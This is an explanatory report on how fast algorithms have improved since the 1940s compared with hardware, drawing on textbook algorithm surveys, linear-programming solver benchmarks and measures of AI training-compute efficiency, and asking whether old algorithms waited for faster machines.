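# Algorithmic progress since the 1940s, and whether old algorithms became practical as hardware improved

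## What algorithmic progress is and how it is told apart from faster hardware

Algorithmic progress is a reduction in the amount of computation needed to reach a fixed result, with the hardware held constant. An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions for turning an input, such as a road map, into an answer, such as the shortest route between two towns. Most problems can be solved by more than one algorithm, and some algorithms need far fewer steps than others. Both algorithms and hardware have improved since the 1940s, so a user who gets an answer sooner can't tell from the waiting time alone which improvement was responsible.

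Insertion sort and merge sort can both put a million names in alphabetical order. Insertion sort takes the names one at a time and moves each back past the names already in order until it reaches its place. If the list starts in reverse order, the second name has to pass one other, the third two, and the last 999,999. That adds up to about n²/2 comparisons, where n is the number of names, or 500 billion. Merge sort cuts the list in half repeatedly until every piece holds a single name, then joins the pieces in pairs, comparing only the names at the front of the two pieces at each step. Each round of joining takes at most a million comparisons, and since a million is about 2²⁰, twenty rounds finish the job. The total is about n log₂ n, or 20 million comparisons.

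On a machine that makes 100 million comparisons a second, insertion sort needs 5,000 seconds, or 83 minutes, to sort a million names. Merge sort needs 20 seconds on a machine a hundred times slower. With ten million names, insertion sort takes almost six days on the fast machine, and merge sort takes about four minutes on the slow one.

### Counting steps

An algorithm family is the set of all algorithms that solve the same problem. The term comes from *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021), which traced 113 families through 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers. Insertion sort and merge sort belong to the same family, which has 18 members.

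To compare algorithms in the same family, computer scientists mostly use asymptotic complexity, which describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, ignoring constant factors. Sherry and Thompson give the example of an algorithm that sorts n file names in 0.5(n² + n) steps, or 500,500 steps for 1,000 names. For large n, the lone n is negligible beside n², and the 0.5 is constant, so computer scientists drop both and write O(n²). This growth rate doesn't depend on hardware, so doubling a long list requires about four times as many steps on any computer.

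The 0.5 is the leading constant, a fixed multiplier on the step count that can matter a good deal in practice. *CPS 130 Homework 1*, an answer sheet from a university course, compares an insertion sort that takes 8n² steps with a merge sort that takes 64n log n. Merge sort's step count grows more slowly but has a larger constant, so insertion sort takes fewer steps for lists of up to 43 names (the crossover size). At a million names, merge sort takes about 6,000 times fewer steps, even with the constants included.

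The number of steps also depends on the input. Insertion sort needs only about one comparison per name if the list is already in order. Sherry and Thompson use the worst case, the largest number of steps that any input of a given size can require, because it needs no assumption about typical inputs and because research papers report it most often. But quicksort, a widely used sorting method, takes about n log n steps on average and n² at worst, so it does not count as an improvement by this measure.

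With these conventions, the size of an improvement is the number of steps the old algorithm takes at input size n, divided by the number the new algorithm takes at the same n. This ratio usually changes with n. Going from n steps to log n is a twofold gain when n is 4 and a fourfold gain when n is 16, so a claim that "algorithms improved tenfold" means little without a problem size.

The maximum subarray problem, which asks for the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum, is an example of algorithmic progress. Sherry and Thompson begin its history in 1977 with Ulf Grenander's brute-force method, which takes n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Grenander then reduced this to n², Michael Shamos to n log n, and Joseph Kadane, in 1982, to n. For a million numbers, these improvements cut the work from 10¹⁸ steps to 10⁶, or from about 32 years to a millisecond at a billion steps a second.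 Sherry and Thompson don't count another n-step method, which David Gries found later in 1982, because it didn't improve the complexity, and no method since has done so. Gordon (2021), in *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, writes that algorithms in general improve in large, infrequent jumps, whereas hardware has improved smoothly.

### Faster machines

The best-known description of hardware progress is Moore's Law. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. The law concerns the number of components, but for decades speed increased too, following a pattern called Dennard scaling. Algorithmica's *Modern Hardware* explains that making transistors 30% smaller in each dimension fits twice as many into the same area (0.7² is about 0.5), lets the chip's clock run about 40% faster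 (1/0.7 is about 1.4), and leaves the power per unit of area unchanged. An old program therefore ran faster on a new chip without any changes to its code.

Comparing progress in hardware with progress in algorithms requires a measure of how fast machines run actual programs. The usual measure is SPECint, a set of benchmarks from the non-profit Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC). Its programs do tasks such as compressing data and translating code, which mainly involve whole numbers and symbols. The score for each program is the time it takes on a reference machine divided by the time it takes on the machine being tested. In an example from SPEC, a program that plays the board game Othello took 37,556 seconds on the reference machine and 2,956 on the tested machine, for a score of 12.7. The overall result is the geometric mean, a type of average, of the programs' scores.

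SPECint scores compare different machines running the same programs, while a study of algorithmic progress keeps the machine fixed and changes the program. Sherry and Thompson use the growth of SPECint scores from 1978 to 2017 as their hardware baseline. This baseline includes some software progress, because testers receive the benchmarks as source code and the scores depend partly on the compiler that translates it into machine instructions. SPEC (2026) presented its latest edition as an update for advances in compilers as well as processors and memory.

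Dennard scaling broke down around 2005–2007 because transistors had become so small that they leaked current. The leakage heated the chip, so designers could no longer raise clock speeds without overheating it. *Impact of Technology on Computer Architecture*, a set of lecture slides by Alameldeen and Shriraman (2022), reports that clock speed grew about 40% a year before this "power wall" and about 2% a year after it. SPECint performance grew by about 52% a year until roughly 2003, then by 23%, by 12% from 2011, and lately by 3–4%, which lengthened its doubling time from 20 months to about 20 years.

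*CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) plots 9,161 SPEC integer results from 2017 to 2024, which still rose although clock speeds had stalled. The likely reasons are faster memory, larger caches (small stores of data on the chip itself) and better prediction of which instruction comes next.

Transistor counts kept rising, and designers spent the extra transistors on parallel hardware, which does many things at once, such as several processor cores on one chip or thousands of small arithmetic units. A faster serial chip speeds up nearly any program, but a parallel chip only speeds up work that divides into independent pieces. If 1% of a program's running time goes to steps that must run in sequence, adding processors can make the program at most a hundred times faster.

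The work of running neural networks, the basis of current AI, is easy to split among processors because it consists mostly of multiplications and additions that can be done at the same time. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, performance per chip on this kind of arithmetic has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, a little faster than SPECint scores grew in their best decades. Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022 cost six times as much as its P100 of 2016 and did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Whether hardware progress has slowed since the 2000s therefore depends a lot on the program.

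Parallel hardware also makes it harder to separate algorithmic progress from faster hardware. Sherry and Thompson don't count a parallel version of an old algorithm as an improvement, since it spreads the same amount of work over more processors. That is consistent with defining progress as a fall in computation, but it leaves out a lot of clever programming. Low-precision arithmetic is even harder to classify. Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's throughput, and AI chips have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. The gain required both new chips and research into how to train networks with such coarse numbers, so it could reasonably be credited to either hardware or algorithms.

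### Progress without an exact answer

Unlike a sorted list, which is either right or wrong, a neural network that labels photographs is right some of the time. It contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them, example by example, until the outputs are good enough. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) explain that the textbook analysis doesn't carry over because the answers are approximate and there is no clear equivalent of n for how hard the problem is. AI researchers had mostly reported record accuracies instead, ignoring the computation required, and those records are hard to interpret. A five-point rise in accuracy cuts the errors by a bit less than half if it is from 89% to 94%, but about 500-fold if it is from 94.99% to 99.99%.

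Their solution was to fix the performance and count the operations. As the target they took the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the correct label was among AlexNet's top five guesses 79.1% of the time. For each later network they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images in one pass through the data, and then by the number of passes it took to match AlexNet. The product is the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. It doesn't depend on how fast the chip is, so a fall in it counts as algorithmic progress. (They leave out savings from low-precision arithmetic and from keeping the chips busier.)

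*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) approximates the compute used to train a language model as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The paper counts one method as twice as good as another if it gets the same benchmark result with half the compute.

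The general name for that factor is the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, lay out the calculation:

1. Train a model with compute C, without the improvement, and measure its performance.
2. Train a model with the same compute C and the improvement, and measure its (higher) performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach that higher performance.
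4. Divide C′ by C.

If the old method would need five times the compute to catch up, the gain is 5. The third step is usually the weak one, because the large old-style model often doesn't exist, and researchers have to infer its performance from smaller ones or settle for a lower bound. Davidson and colleagues also warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark needn't be equivalent to five times the training overall. Teaching a model to use a calculator, for instance, mostly helps with arithmetic. The gain may also vary with C, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a function of compute rather than a single number.

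Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a reference method. Hernandez and Brown explain the idea by asking what it would have taken to "scale up" the models of 2012 until they matched those of 2018, using more compute, parameters and data, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares the effective compute of GPT-2 and GPT-4, two OpenAI language models released about four years apart. GPT-4 took roughly 10,000 times as much training compute. If methods became three times as efficient every year, the gain over four years would be a factor of 3⁴, or about 80, giving GPT-4 about 800,000 times the effective compute of GPT-2. The 10,000 is based on estimates of the operations OpenAI ran, but the 80 depends on the assumed yearly rate. If efficiency only doubled each year, that factor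 would be 16 and the total would be 160,000.

Algorithmic progress is also harder to isolate in AI than in sorting because AI developers choose their training data, and better data can reduce the compute needed without any change to the algorithm. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* therefore uses the term "software progress" for the fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, whether from better algorithms or better data.

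### The questions in dispute

This report covers how fast algorithms have improved, from the textbook problems of the 1940s to the training of current AI models, and whether old algorithms came into use because hardware made them practical. The second question affects how to interpret any answer to the first. An algorithm can go unused for decades after publication, until machines are fast enough or problems large enough to make it worth running. When it is finally used, it isn't obvious whether to credit the algorithm or the hardware for the improvement.

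There are three main views of where progress comes from. One holds that algorithms are a separate source of progress about as large as hardware, or larger. In 2010 the US president's science advisers wrote that in many areas the gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded even the dramatic performance gains due to increased processor speed". Another holds that hardware sets the pace and ideas become practical only as it improves. In a modern version of this view, Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growing compute budgets, more than a stream of new inventions, may explain most of the measured gains in language models. The third view is specific to AI and is the title of a 2025 essay by Beren Millidge, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*.

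## The case that algorithms are a separate source of progress, as large as hardware

The best-known evidence for this view is a single production-planning problem. *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, says the problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 with that year's computers and algorithms, but took about a minute in 2003. The council attributed a factor of about 1,000 in this 43-million-fold speedup to faster processors and a factor of about 43,000 to better algorithms. The example came from the Berlin mathematician Martin Grötschel and appeared in the report under the title "Progress in Algorithms Beats Moore's Law".

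The model was a linear program with 1,584,000 variables and 401,640 constraints. Solving a linear program means choosing values for the variables, such as how much of each product to make each week, to minimize total cost while satisfying constraints, such as the machine hours available. Both the cost and the constraints must be expressed as sums of the variables, each multiplied by a fixed number.

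*Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby 2017) gives the timings behind the example. Robert Bixby helped create CPLEX, a commercial program for solving such models, and the test ran three of its releases on the same 2.0 GHz Pentium 4 computer. The 1988 release, started on 13 November 2002, took 29.8 days. The 1997 release took 1.5 hours and the 2003 release took 59.1 seconds, so the 43,500-fold speedup came entirely from the software. The 82 years appear to have been calculated, because 29.8 days multiplied by 1,000 is almost exactly 82 years. If so, only the factor for algorithms was measured, and the factor of 1,000 for hardware is a round estimate.

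Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, recalls a general feeling in the mid-1980s that the simplex algorithm, after nearly 40 years of development, could not be improved much further. The algorithm, which George Dantzig proposed in 1947, moves from corner to corner of the region of permitted plans until no neighbouring corner is better. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a method that travels through the interior of the region instead, and competition between the two methods revived work on both. Programmers turned a variant called the dual simplex algorithm into a general-purpose solver, found better rules for choosing the next corner, and found ways to skip the zeros that fill most of the coefficient table in a large model. They may have needed better machines to develop these methods, but the 2003 release was faster than the 1988 release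 when both ran on the same Pentium 4.

But the planning model is an unusually favourable case, even within linear programming. Over a whole test set, Bixby found that CPLEX became about 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004, independent of hardware, while machines became about 1,600 times faster. The gain on the planning model is 13 times that average for CPLEX, and even the average is generous, because it uses the fastest of three algorithms for each model. Over the test set, the speedup from algorithms was therefore about twice the speedup from hardware, compared with 43 times on the planning model.

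The measured gain from algorithms also depends on the years chosen. Bixby reports essentially no improvement in the standard linear programming algorithms after 2004. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, estimate the gain over those two decades at about ninefold from algorithms and twentyfold from hardware.

The council called the planning model "just one example". Its only other figure, also from Grötschel, was a roughly 30,000-fold gain between 1991 and 2008 in mixed integer programming, which is linear programming in which some variables must be whole numbers. The council gave no numbers for speech recognition, translation and chess, saying that those programs had improved in quality as much as in speed. Two closely related problems are weak evidence for a claim about "many areas".

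### Six domains

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace collected records from a wider range of fields for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She concluded that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware, and that progress was mostly smooth on a scale of years.

| Domain | Progress | Hardware's part |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability | 5–15% a year | Little (similar machines) |
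| Chess and Go | About 50 rating points a year in chess, one rank a year in Go | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year | Unclear |
| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
| Operations research | Speed doubled yearly in mixed integer programming | None (one machine) |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy | Not separated |

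For games, a rough estimate of the contribution from algorithms comes from subtracting hardware's probable contribution from the total improvement. Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead means scoring about three points in every four games. In 2008 a Swedish ratings list moved its programs to machines with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and the average program gained 120 points. At about the same time the list added a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, so both changes raised the top rating. Other lists, which had not changed their machines, also show a large jump for that program. On equal hardware, an early version of Rybka from 2006 rated about 200 points below a later version. From limited evidence like this, Grace judged that hardware accounted for about half of the progress in chess, and she called the estimates very noisy.

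Progress in factoring is even harder to divide between algorithms and hardware. The largest number factored grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, but the processor time spent on the records rose about ten-thousand-fold after 1990. It is impossible to tell how much the methods improved without knowing how many digits a fixed amount of computation could handle in each year.

The cleanest data come from competitions in Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Grace compared 189 industrial and handcrafted formulas that appeared in two consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011. On average the best time fell by 35% in two years, or 19% a year. Speed therefore rose by about 24% a year, almost exactly the rate at which SPECint scores were growing at the time. The organisers switched to newer machines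 in 2011, which may explain a little of the gain. Grace's summary gives a range of 5–15% a year, which is lower than her tables suggest. Times fell faster for harder formulas, by 24% a year for those that had taken more than 100 seconds, compared with 9% for those that had taken less than a second.

In the same field, the choice of examples can greatly affect how fast progress appears. A satisfiability researcher compiled a retrospective collection to illustrate fast progress. It includes a formula that took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001. Faster hardware accounts for an unknown part of this 180,000-fold gain. At the rate Grace found in the competitions, the gain over those seven years would have been between four- and fivefold.

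She acknowledged that people tend to report on algorithms that have improved a lot, so she advised treating many of the estimates as optimistic and relying more on competitions, whose organisers choose the problems before anyone knows the results. Her physics curves came from a 2004 report written to argue for investment in large simulations. Mixed integer programming had attracted attention because its solvers had become so much faster. She wrote that Grötschel's planning model was "very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups". She also expected faster progress on anything easy to measure than on the vaguer qualities that users care about.

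AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats the range of 50 to 100% "with low confidence" and warns that nobody has updated the figures since 2013, although machine learning sped up soon afterwards. Even if the range is right, it makes algorithms only roughly as important as hardware, which is a weaker claim than the council's. Algorithms did contribute far more than hardware in one case that Grace mentions, the simulation of model spin systems (simplified models of magnets). According to the 2004 report, faster computers sped up these simulations a thousandfold between 1970 and 1995, and better algorithms sped them up by a further factor of ten million.

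### 113 textbook problems

Sherry and Thompson dealt with the selection problem by leaving the choice of problems to textbook authors. They picked 11 subfields, such as cryptography, databases and bioinformatics, from the syllabuses of 20 leading universities. For each subfield, they took one textbook from each decade since the 1960s, where one existed, for a total of 57 textbooks. Each problem discussed in a textbook counted as an algorithm family if at least one research paper addressed it, which excluded classroom exercises such as the Tower of Hanoi. The 113 families average eight algorithms each, but only 1.44 improvements in asymptotic complexity after the first algorithm.

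To get a yearly rate, they take the gain from the first algorithm to the latest at a chosen input size and spread it evenly over t years, like compound interest:

yearly rate = (first algorithm's steps ÷ latest algorithm's steps)^(1/t) − 1

Years before 1940 don't count towards t. Otherwise a method from ancient Greece would have a rate close to zero however much it improved in the computer age.

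Algorithms for the maximum subarray problem improved from n³ steps to n, so the gain depends on the length of the list. For a million numbers, the gain is a factor of 10¹². Spread over the 42 years from 1977 to 2019, that is 10^(12/42) − 1, or 93% a year. For a thousand numbers, the gain is 10⁶, or 39% a year, and for a billion it is 10¹⁸, or 168% a year.

For comparison, Sherry and Thompson's *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft of the survey, puts the improvement in hardware since 1978 at 50,000-fold. That is about 32% a year up to 2017.

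| Input size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median family's yearly rate | Maximum subarray's yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% | 39% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 93% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | 168% |

The median family improved more slowly than hardware at all three sizes, even at a billion inputs. Over 40 years, 15% a year multiplies speed by about 270, and 32% a year multiplies it by about 66,000. Sherry and Thompson calculate that the median family overtakes hardware only at about 1.06 trillion inputs. They write that 30–43% of families matched or beat hardware on "moderate-sized problems", by which they mean a million to a billion inputs.

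Much of the rise from 18% to 43% follows from arithmetic. A faster chip speeds up a program by the same factor whatever the size of the input, while a move from n² steps to n speeds it up by a factor of n. At 32% a year, hardware takes about 25 years to deliver a factor of a thousand, 50 years to deliver a million and 75 years to deliver a billion. A family that went from n² to n is therefore ahead of hardware if its first algorithm is more recent than the period hardware needs to deliver a factor of n. Such an improvement can hardly outpace hardware on inputs of a thousand, but on inputs of a billion it does so for nearly any problem that computer scientists have studied since the Second World War.

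The best argument that algorithms matter at least as much as hardware is the growth of data. Companies and scientists process far more of it than they used to, and a better algorithm's advantage grows with the size of the input. In the draft, Sherry and Thompson even suggested that better algorithms may have mattered much more than better hardware in creating the "Big Data revolution".

The averages don't show how sharply progress differs between families. Just under half of the families show little or no improvement at any of the three sizes. Some of these problems already have an optimal algorithm, some have attracted little research, and others remain impractical to solve at these sizes with any method. For all these families, faster progress would have to come from hardware or from accepting approximate answers.

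At the other end, 14% of families improved by more than 1,000% a year. Typically their first algorithm took exponential time, in which each additional input multiplies the number of steps, and a later one took polynomial time, such as n² or n³. One such problem is arranging stored items in a search tree so that the popular ones take the fewest comparisons to find. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth found one that takes about n³ steps, and that year Te Chiang Hu and Alan Tucker reduced this to n log n. For a thousand items, n³ is a billion steps, and n log n is about 10,000.

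Hardware can't substitute for an advance of this kind. If a method takes 2ⁿ steps to process n items, a machine twice as fast can handle one more item in the same time. The 50,000-fold improvement in hardware since 1978 would add about 16 items.

Still, the figure of "more than 1,000% a year" describes a change from an impossible computation to a possible one, not a speedup that anyone experienced. With a thousand inputs, an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰¹ of them, so nobody ever ran it at that size. Sherry and Thompson recognise this difficulty when both algorithms are exponential, and count going from 2²ⁿ steps to 2ⁿ as no improvement because both are "too large to do". That is reasonable at a thousand inputs but strict for small problems, since at n = 20 the same change cuts the number of steps by a factor of about a million.

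If the same 14% of families account for the results at each size, they make up most of the 18% that improved faster than hardware at a thousand inputs. In that case, most algorithms at that size either transformed a problem or improved more slowly than hardware.

The results do not depend much on how the algorithms are grouped. The draft had 128 families and the published survey has 113, but the draft's shares of families that beat hardware (17%, 30% and 45%) were close to the published ones, and the median rates were identical. Both versions used the same 57 textbooks, however, so their agreement does not show whether textbooks are a fair sample.

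### Leading constants

All these rates leave out leading constants. If better algorithms usually have larger constants, the survey overstates progress. To check this, Sherry and Thompson counted steps with the constants included wherever they could. Only 11% of the papers state the number of steps, so they worked out many of the rest from pseudocode, the outline of a program that usually accompanies a new algorithm. For example, counting sort goes through its data in four separate loops, so they recorded it as taking 4n steps instead of n.

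In this way they recovered the step counts of the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families. With a million inputs, including the constants barely changed the gains. In the families that went from exponential to polynomial time, the constants shrank by 28% on average.

A constant factor has to be very large to matter against gains of this size. If an algorithm goes from n² steps to n over 40 years but its constant factor quadruples, the speedup on an input of a million items falls from a factor of a million to 250,000. The yearly rate of improvement falls from 41% to 36%, still above the rate for hardware.

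The formula can be checked against running times for the maximum subarray problem. According to *Algorithm Design Techniques*, a chapter in Jon Bentley's *Programming Pearls*, the first program needs fifteen days for 100,000 numbers and the last needs five milliseconds, a speedup of about 260 million. The ratio of n³ to n gives 10 billion, which is about 40 times too high. This is partly because the brute-force method takes about n³/6 additions and the final method probably does several operations for each number. Using the measured speedup lowers the yearly rate at this size from 73% to 59%. The formula still leads to the right conclusion, but it is off by a factor of 40, which is about twice the gain from n log n to n on a list of a million.

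The families without step counts are a bigger concern. Sherry and Thompson point out that a complicated algorithm may have both a larger constant and steps that are harder to count, so the missing 35% may differ systematically from the rest. They give the example of matrix multiplication, where a survey of growth rates counts the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 and its successors as progress because their running times grow more slowly than those of earlier methods. But the constants are so large that, as far as they know, nobody has ever implemented these algorithms.

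Counting steps from pseudocode also treats every step as taking the same amount of time. On a real computer, fetching a number from main memory can take a hundred times as long as adding two numbers that are already in the processor. An algorithm that jumps around in memory may therefore run slower than one that takes more steps but reads memory in order.

### Worst cases, yearly averages and textbooks

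In linear programming, worst-case performance can be very different from performance in ordinary use. The usual forms of the simplex algorithm need exponentially many steps on specially constructed inputs. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan published a method that never takes more than polynomial time, which is the most dramatic kind of improvement by the survey's worst-case standard. Bixby writes that practitioners quickly abandoned it for computation, while simplex remains one of their main tools. Better rules for choosing the next corner and faster handling of zeros greatly improved CPLEX but did not change the worst case, so they would not count as progress by the survey's standard.

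The most famous example of algorithmic progress and the most thorough survey of it therefore measure largely different things. The survey counts some advances that made no difference in practice and omits others that saved users weeks of waiting. It also leaves out approximate methods, which people usually use for problems that are too hard to solve exactly, so it doesn't cover the training of AI models. It isn't clear whether these errors make the final figures too high or too low.

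Yearly averages are misleading in a different way. The maximum subarray problem made all its progress between 1977 and 1982. Over those five years the rate is about 25,000% a year, over the period to 2019 it is 93%, and by 2030 it will be 68% without anything having changed. This doesn't spoil the comparison with hardware, which amounts to asking whether the total gain was larger than the gain from chips over a similar span of years. But a family with a rate of 93% doesn't get 93% faster each year, and nobody should expect it to be faster next year. (Sherry and Thompson themselves found that improvements became rarer after the 1970s.)

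Grace's smooth curves and the survey's sudden jumps are compatible. A chess program or a linear programming solver contains many separate methods, and small improvements to many of them can add up to a fairly steady rise. The survey shows progress on a textbook problem only when someone finds an algorithm with a better growth rate, which happened once or twice per family in about 80 years.

The rates also depend on the starting point, which is often a brute-force method. In the maximum subarray problem, the n² method replaced the n³ one within two years, so the slower one may never have had much use. For a million numbers, starting from n² would reduce the gain from 10¹² to 10⁶ and the yearly rate from 93% to about 39%, which is still slightly faster than hardware. Families with smaller gains could fall behind hardware if measured from a faster starting method.

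The textbooks are a better source than a list of success stories, because they include many families that never improved. Taking a book from each decade also reduces hindsight bias, since an author in the 1960s couldn't know which problems would see large gains later. But authors choose problems partly for their teaching value, and a problem with a series of ever faster solutions is useful for teaching. Bentley devoted his chapter to the maximum subarray problem for that reason. Problems that matter greatly to one industry but make dull lessons are less likely to appear.

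The survey also doesn't measure how much algorithms are used. It weights every problem family equally, although computers spend vastly more time on some problems than on others, so the median family may be a poor guide to the speed of typical computing. The survey understates what users gained if the heavily used problems are among the 14%, and overstates it if they are among the nearly half that did not improve. It also counts each improvement from the date of publication, even if programmers adopt it decades later or never.

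## The case that hardware sets the pace and ideas wait for it

In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson noted that algorithms seemed to have improved almost as fast as computer hardware, which had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, a pace that few other useful products have come near. Huge companies make chips, with great economies of scale and closely coordinated internal research, while algorithms come from many small groups, each working mainly on its own kind of problem and copying what it can from the others. Hanson thought such different processes were unlikely to move at the same speed by chance, so he looked for a common cause.

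He considered four explanations for why hardware and algorithms improve at similar rates. The first was that both are digital, but many other digital technologies improve more slowly. The second was that both fields rely on software tools, but people in those fields don't usually give the tools much of the credit. The third was that better algorithms might make each new generation of chips possible, but that was not the story he had heard. The remaining explanation was that better hardware drives progress in algorithms. Perhaps there are always plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, and researchers can explore more of them as machines get cheaper.

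The coincidence now looks weaker than it did in 2013. Hanson took his figures from a draft of Grace's report and from the production-planning example, both biased towards problems with large gains. In Sherry and Thompson's later survey, the median algorithm family improved more slowly than hardware, and rates varied enormously between families. A common cause could still explain the progress of chess programs and linear programming solvers, which improved about as fast as chips, but it is a less natural explanation for the textbook problems.

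Hanson soon added another way hardware could drive software. People might already know of better algorithms that have too much overhead for small machines, and switch to them as machines grow. His original idea was that researchers need computing power to find algorithms, which would mean hardware affects when they are invented. If overhead is the obstacle, an algorithm can be published at any time, and hardware affects only when people start using it.

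### Cheaper machines and more experiments

Fifteen years earlier, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) had claimed that AI programs improve at the same pace as researchers get faster machines. Moravec's main evidence was a long period of stagnation. General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second), because AI groups multiplied and bought cheaper and cheaper machines. After 1990 the power available to a program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive cars across the country. Chess programs had improved even during the stagnation, and their developers had always been able to use the largest computers because manufacturers wanted the publicity.

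Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whose computer was supposed to set the pace of AI. If it was the typical researcher's, a funder could speed up AI by firing almost all the researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. He added that many AI researchers had avoided chess and speech recognition because those fields seemed to be limited by processing power. They had chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much knowledge a program had, and there was no particular reason for progress on those to follow the hardware.

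Moravec replied with a small model in which a thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year and use a 100-MIPS workstation that costs the same. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a millionfold increase, so if the price of computing halves every year, the workstations are fast enough in year 20. Ten researchers could each have a $10 million machine, which would be fast enough in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, since many discoveries depend on luck. He still called computer power "the pacing factor for AI", but in his model it is a limit only when enough people are experimenting.

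Hanson answered that the argument needed a production function, an equation giving the rate of successful trials for any combination of researchers and computing power. He noted that if adding researchers never became less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated such a function from the spending of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. The key number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a company can replace computing power with researchers. It is the percentage by which the company increases its research computing per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. If the elasticity is well above 1, extra researchers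 can make up for a shortage of machines. The view that hardware sets the pace suggests a value near 0, at which extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more machines.

Whitfill and Wu's estimate was 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, and about zero when they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The results differ because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, but models grew so fast that a full-size experiment became more expensive.

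Neither number is reliable. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year. This assumption fixes the number of possible full-size experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate near zero badly wrong. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and that only about a tenth of this went to the final training of released models, which implies a very different ratio. An error of the same factor every year would not affect the results, but a change in the true ratio over the decade would distort both estimates. The main difference between the two models is whether research needs larger experiments as the best AI models grow, or whether small experiments remain just as informative.

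Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used to train Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computation went into the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. A quarter needed a negligible amount. For the rest, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, while computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold, so researchers were also spending more. But about half of the 36 would have been possible with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, or on no more than eight H100 chips. The estimates cover only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and most later tests on larger models. Even so, they suggest that many useful ideas can be developed without the biggest machines.

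However, these experiments need little computation only by recent standards. One of the innovations is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its inventors tested it in 2017 on one machine with eight graphics chips, using about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. A 500-MIPS computer of the kind Moravec described in 1998 would have needed about 2,500 years to do the same work, even at one operation per instruction. Hardware can therefore make an idea impossible to test for decades, then stop being much of an obstacle within a few years.

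### Known algorithms with too much overhead

Overhead can delay an algorithm even if nobody needs an experiment to discover it. Suppose an old algorithm takes a·n^α steps to process n items, and a new one takes b·n^β, where β is smaller than α and b is larger than a. The new algorithm's cost grows more slowly, but it has a larger leading constant. The two cost the same when

a·n^α = b·n^β

Dividing both sides by a·n^β gives n^(α−β) = b/a, so the crossover size is

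n = (b/a)^(1/(α−β))

For example, if the old method takes n² steps and the new one takes 10,000·n, then b/a is 10,000 and α−β is 1, so the crossover size is 10,000 items. The table shows how many items each method can handle as machines improve, assuming the number of steps a user can run doubles every two years.

| Steps available | Old method | New method | Years since the million-step machine |
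|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1,000 items | 100 items | 0 |
| 10⁸ | 10,000 items | 10,000 items | 13 |
| 10¹⁰ | 100,000 items | 1 million items | 27 |
| 10¹² | 1 million items | 100 million items | 40 |

On the million-step machine, nobody has a reason to use the new method, even if it was published years earlier. Forty years later, better hardware alone lets the old method handle a million items instead of 1,000, and the new method can handle 100 times as many as that. The new method has this advantage only because the hardware made problems of more than 10,000 items practical.

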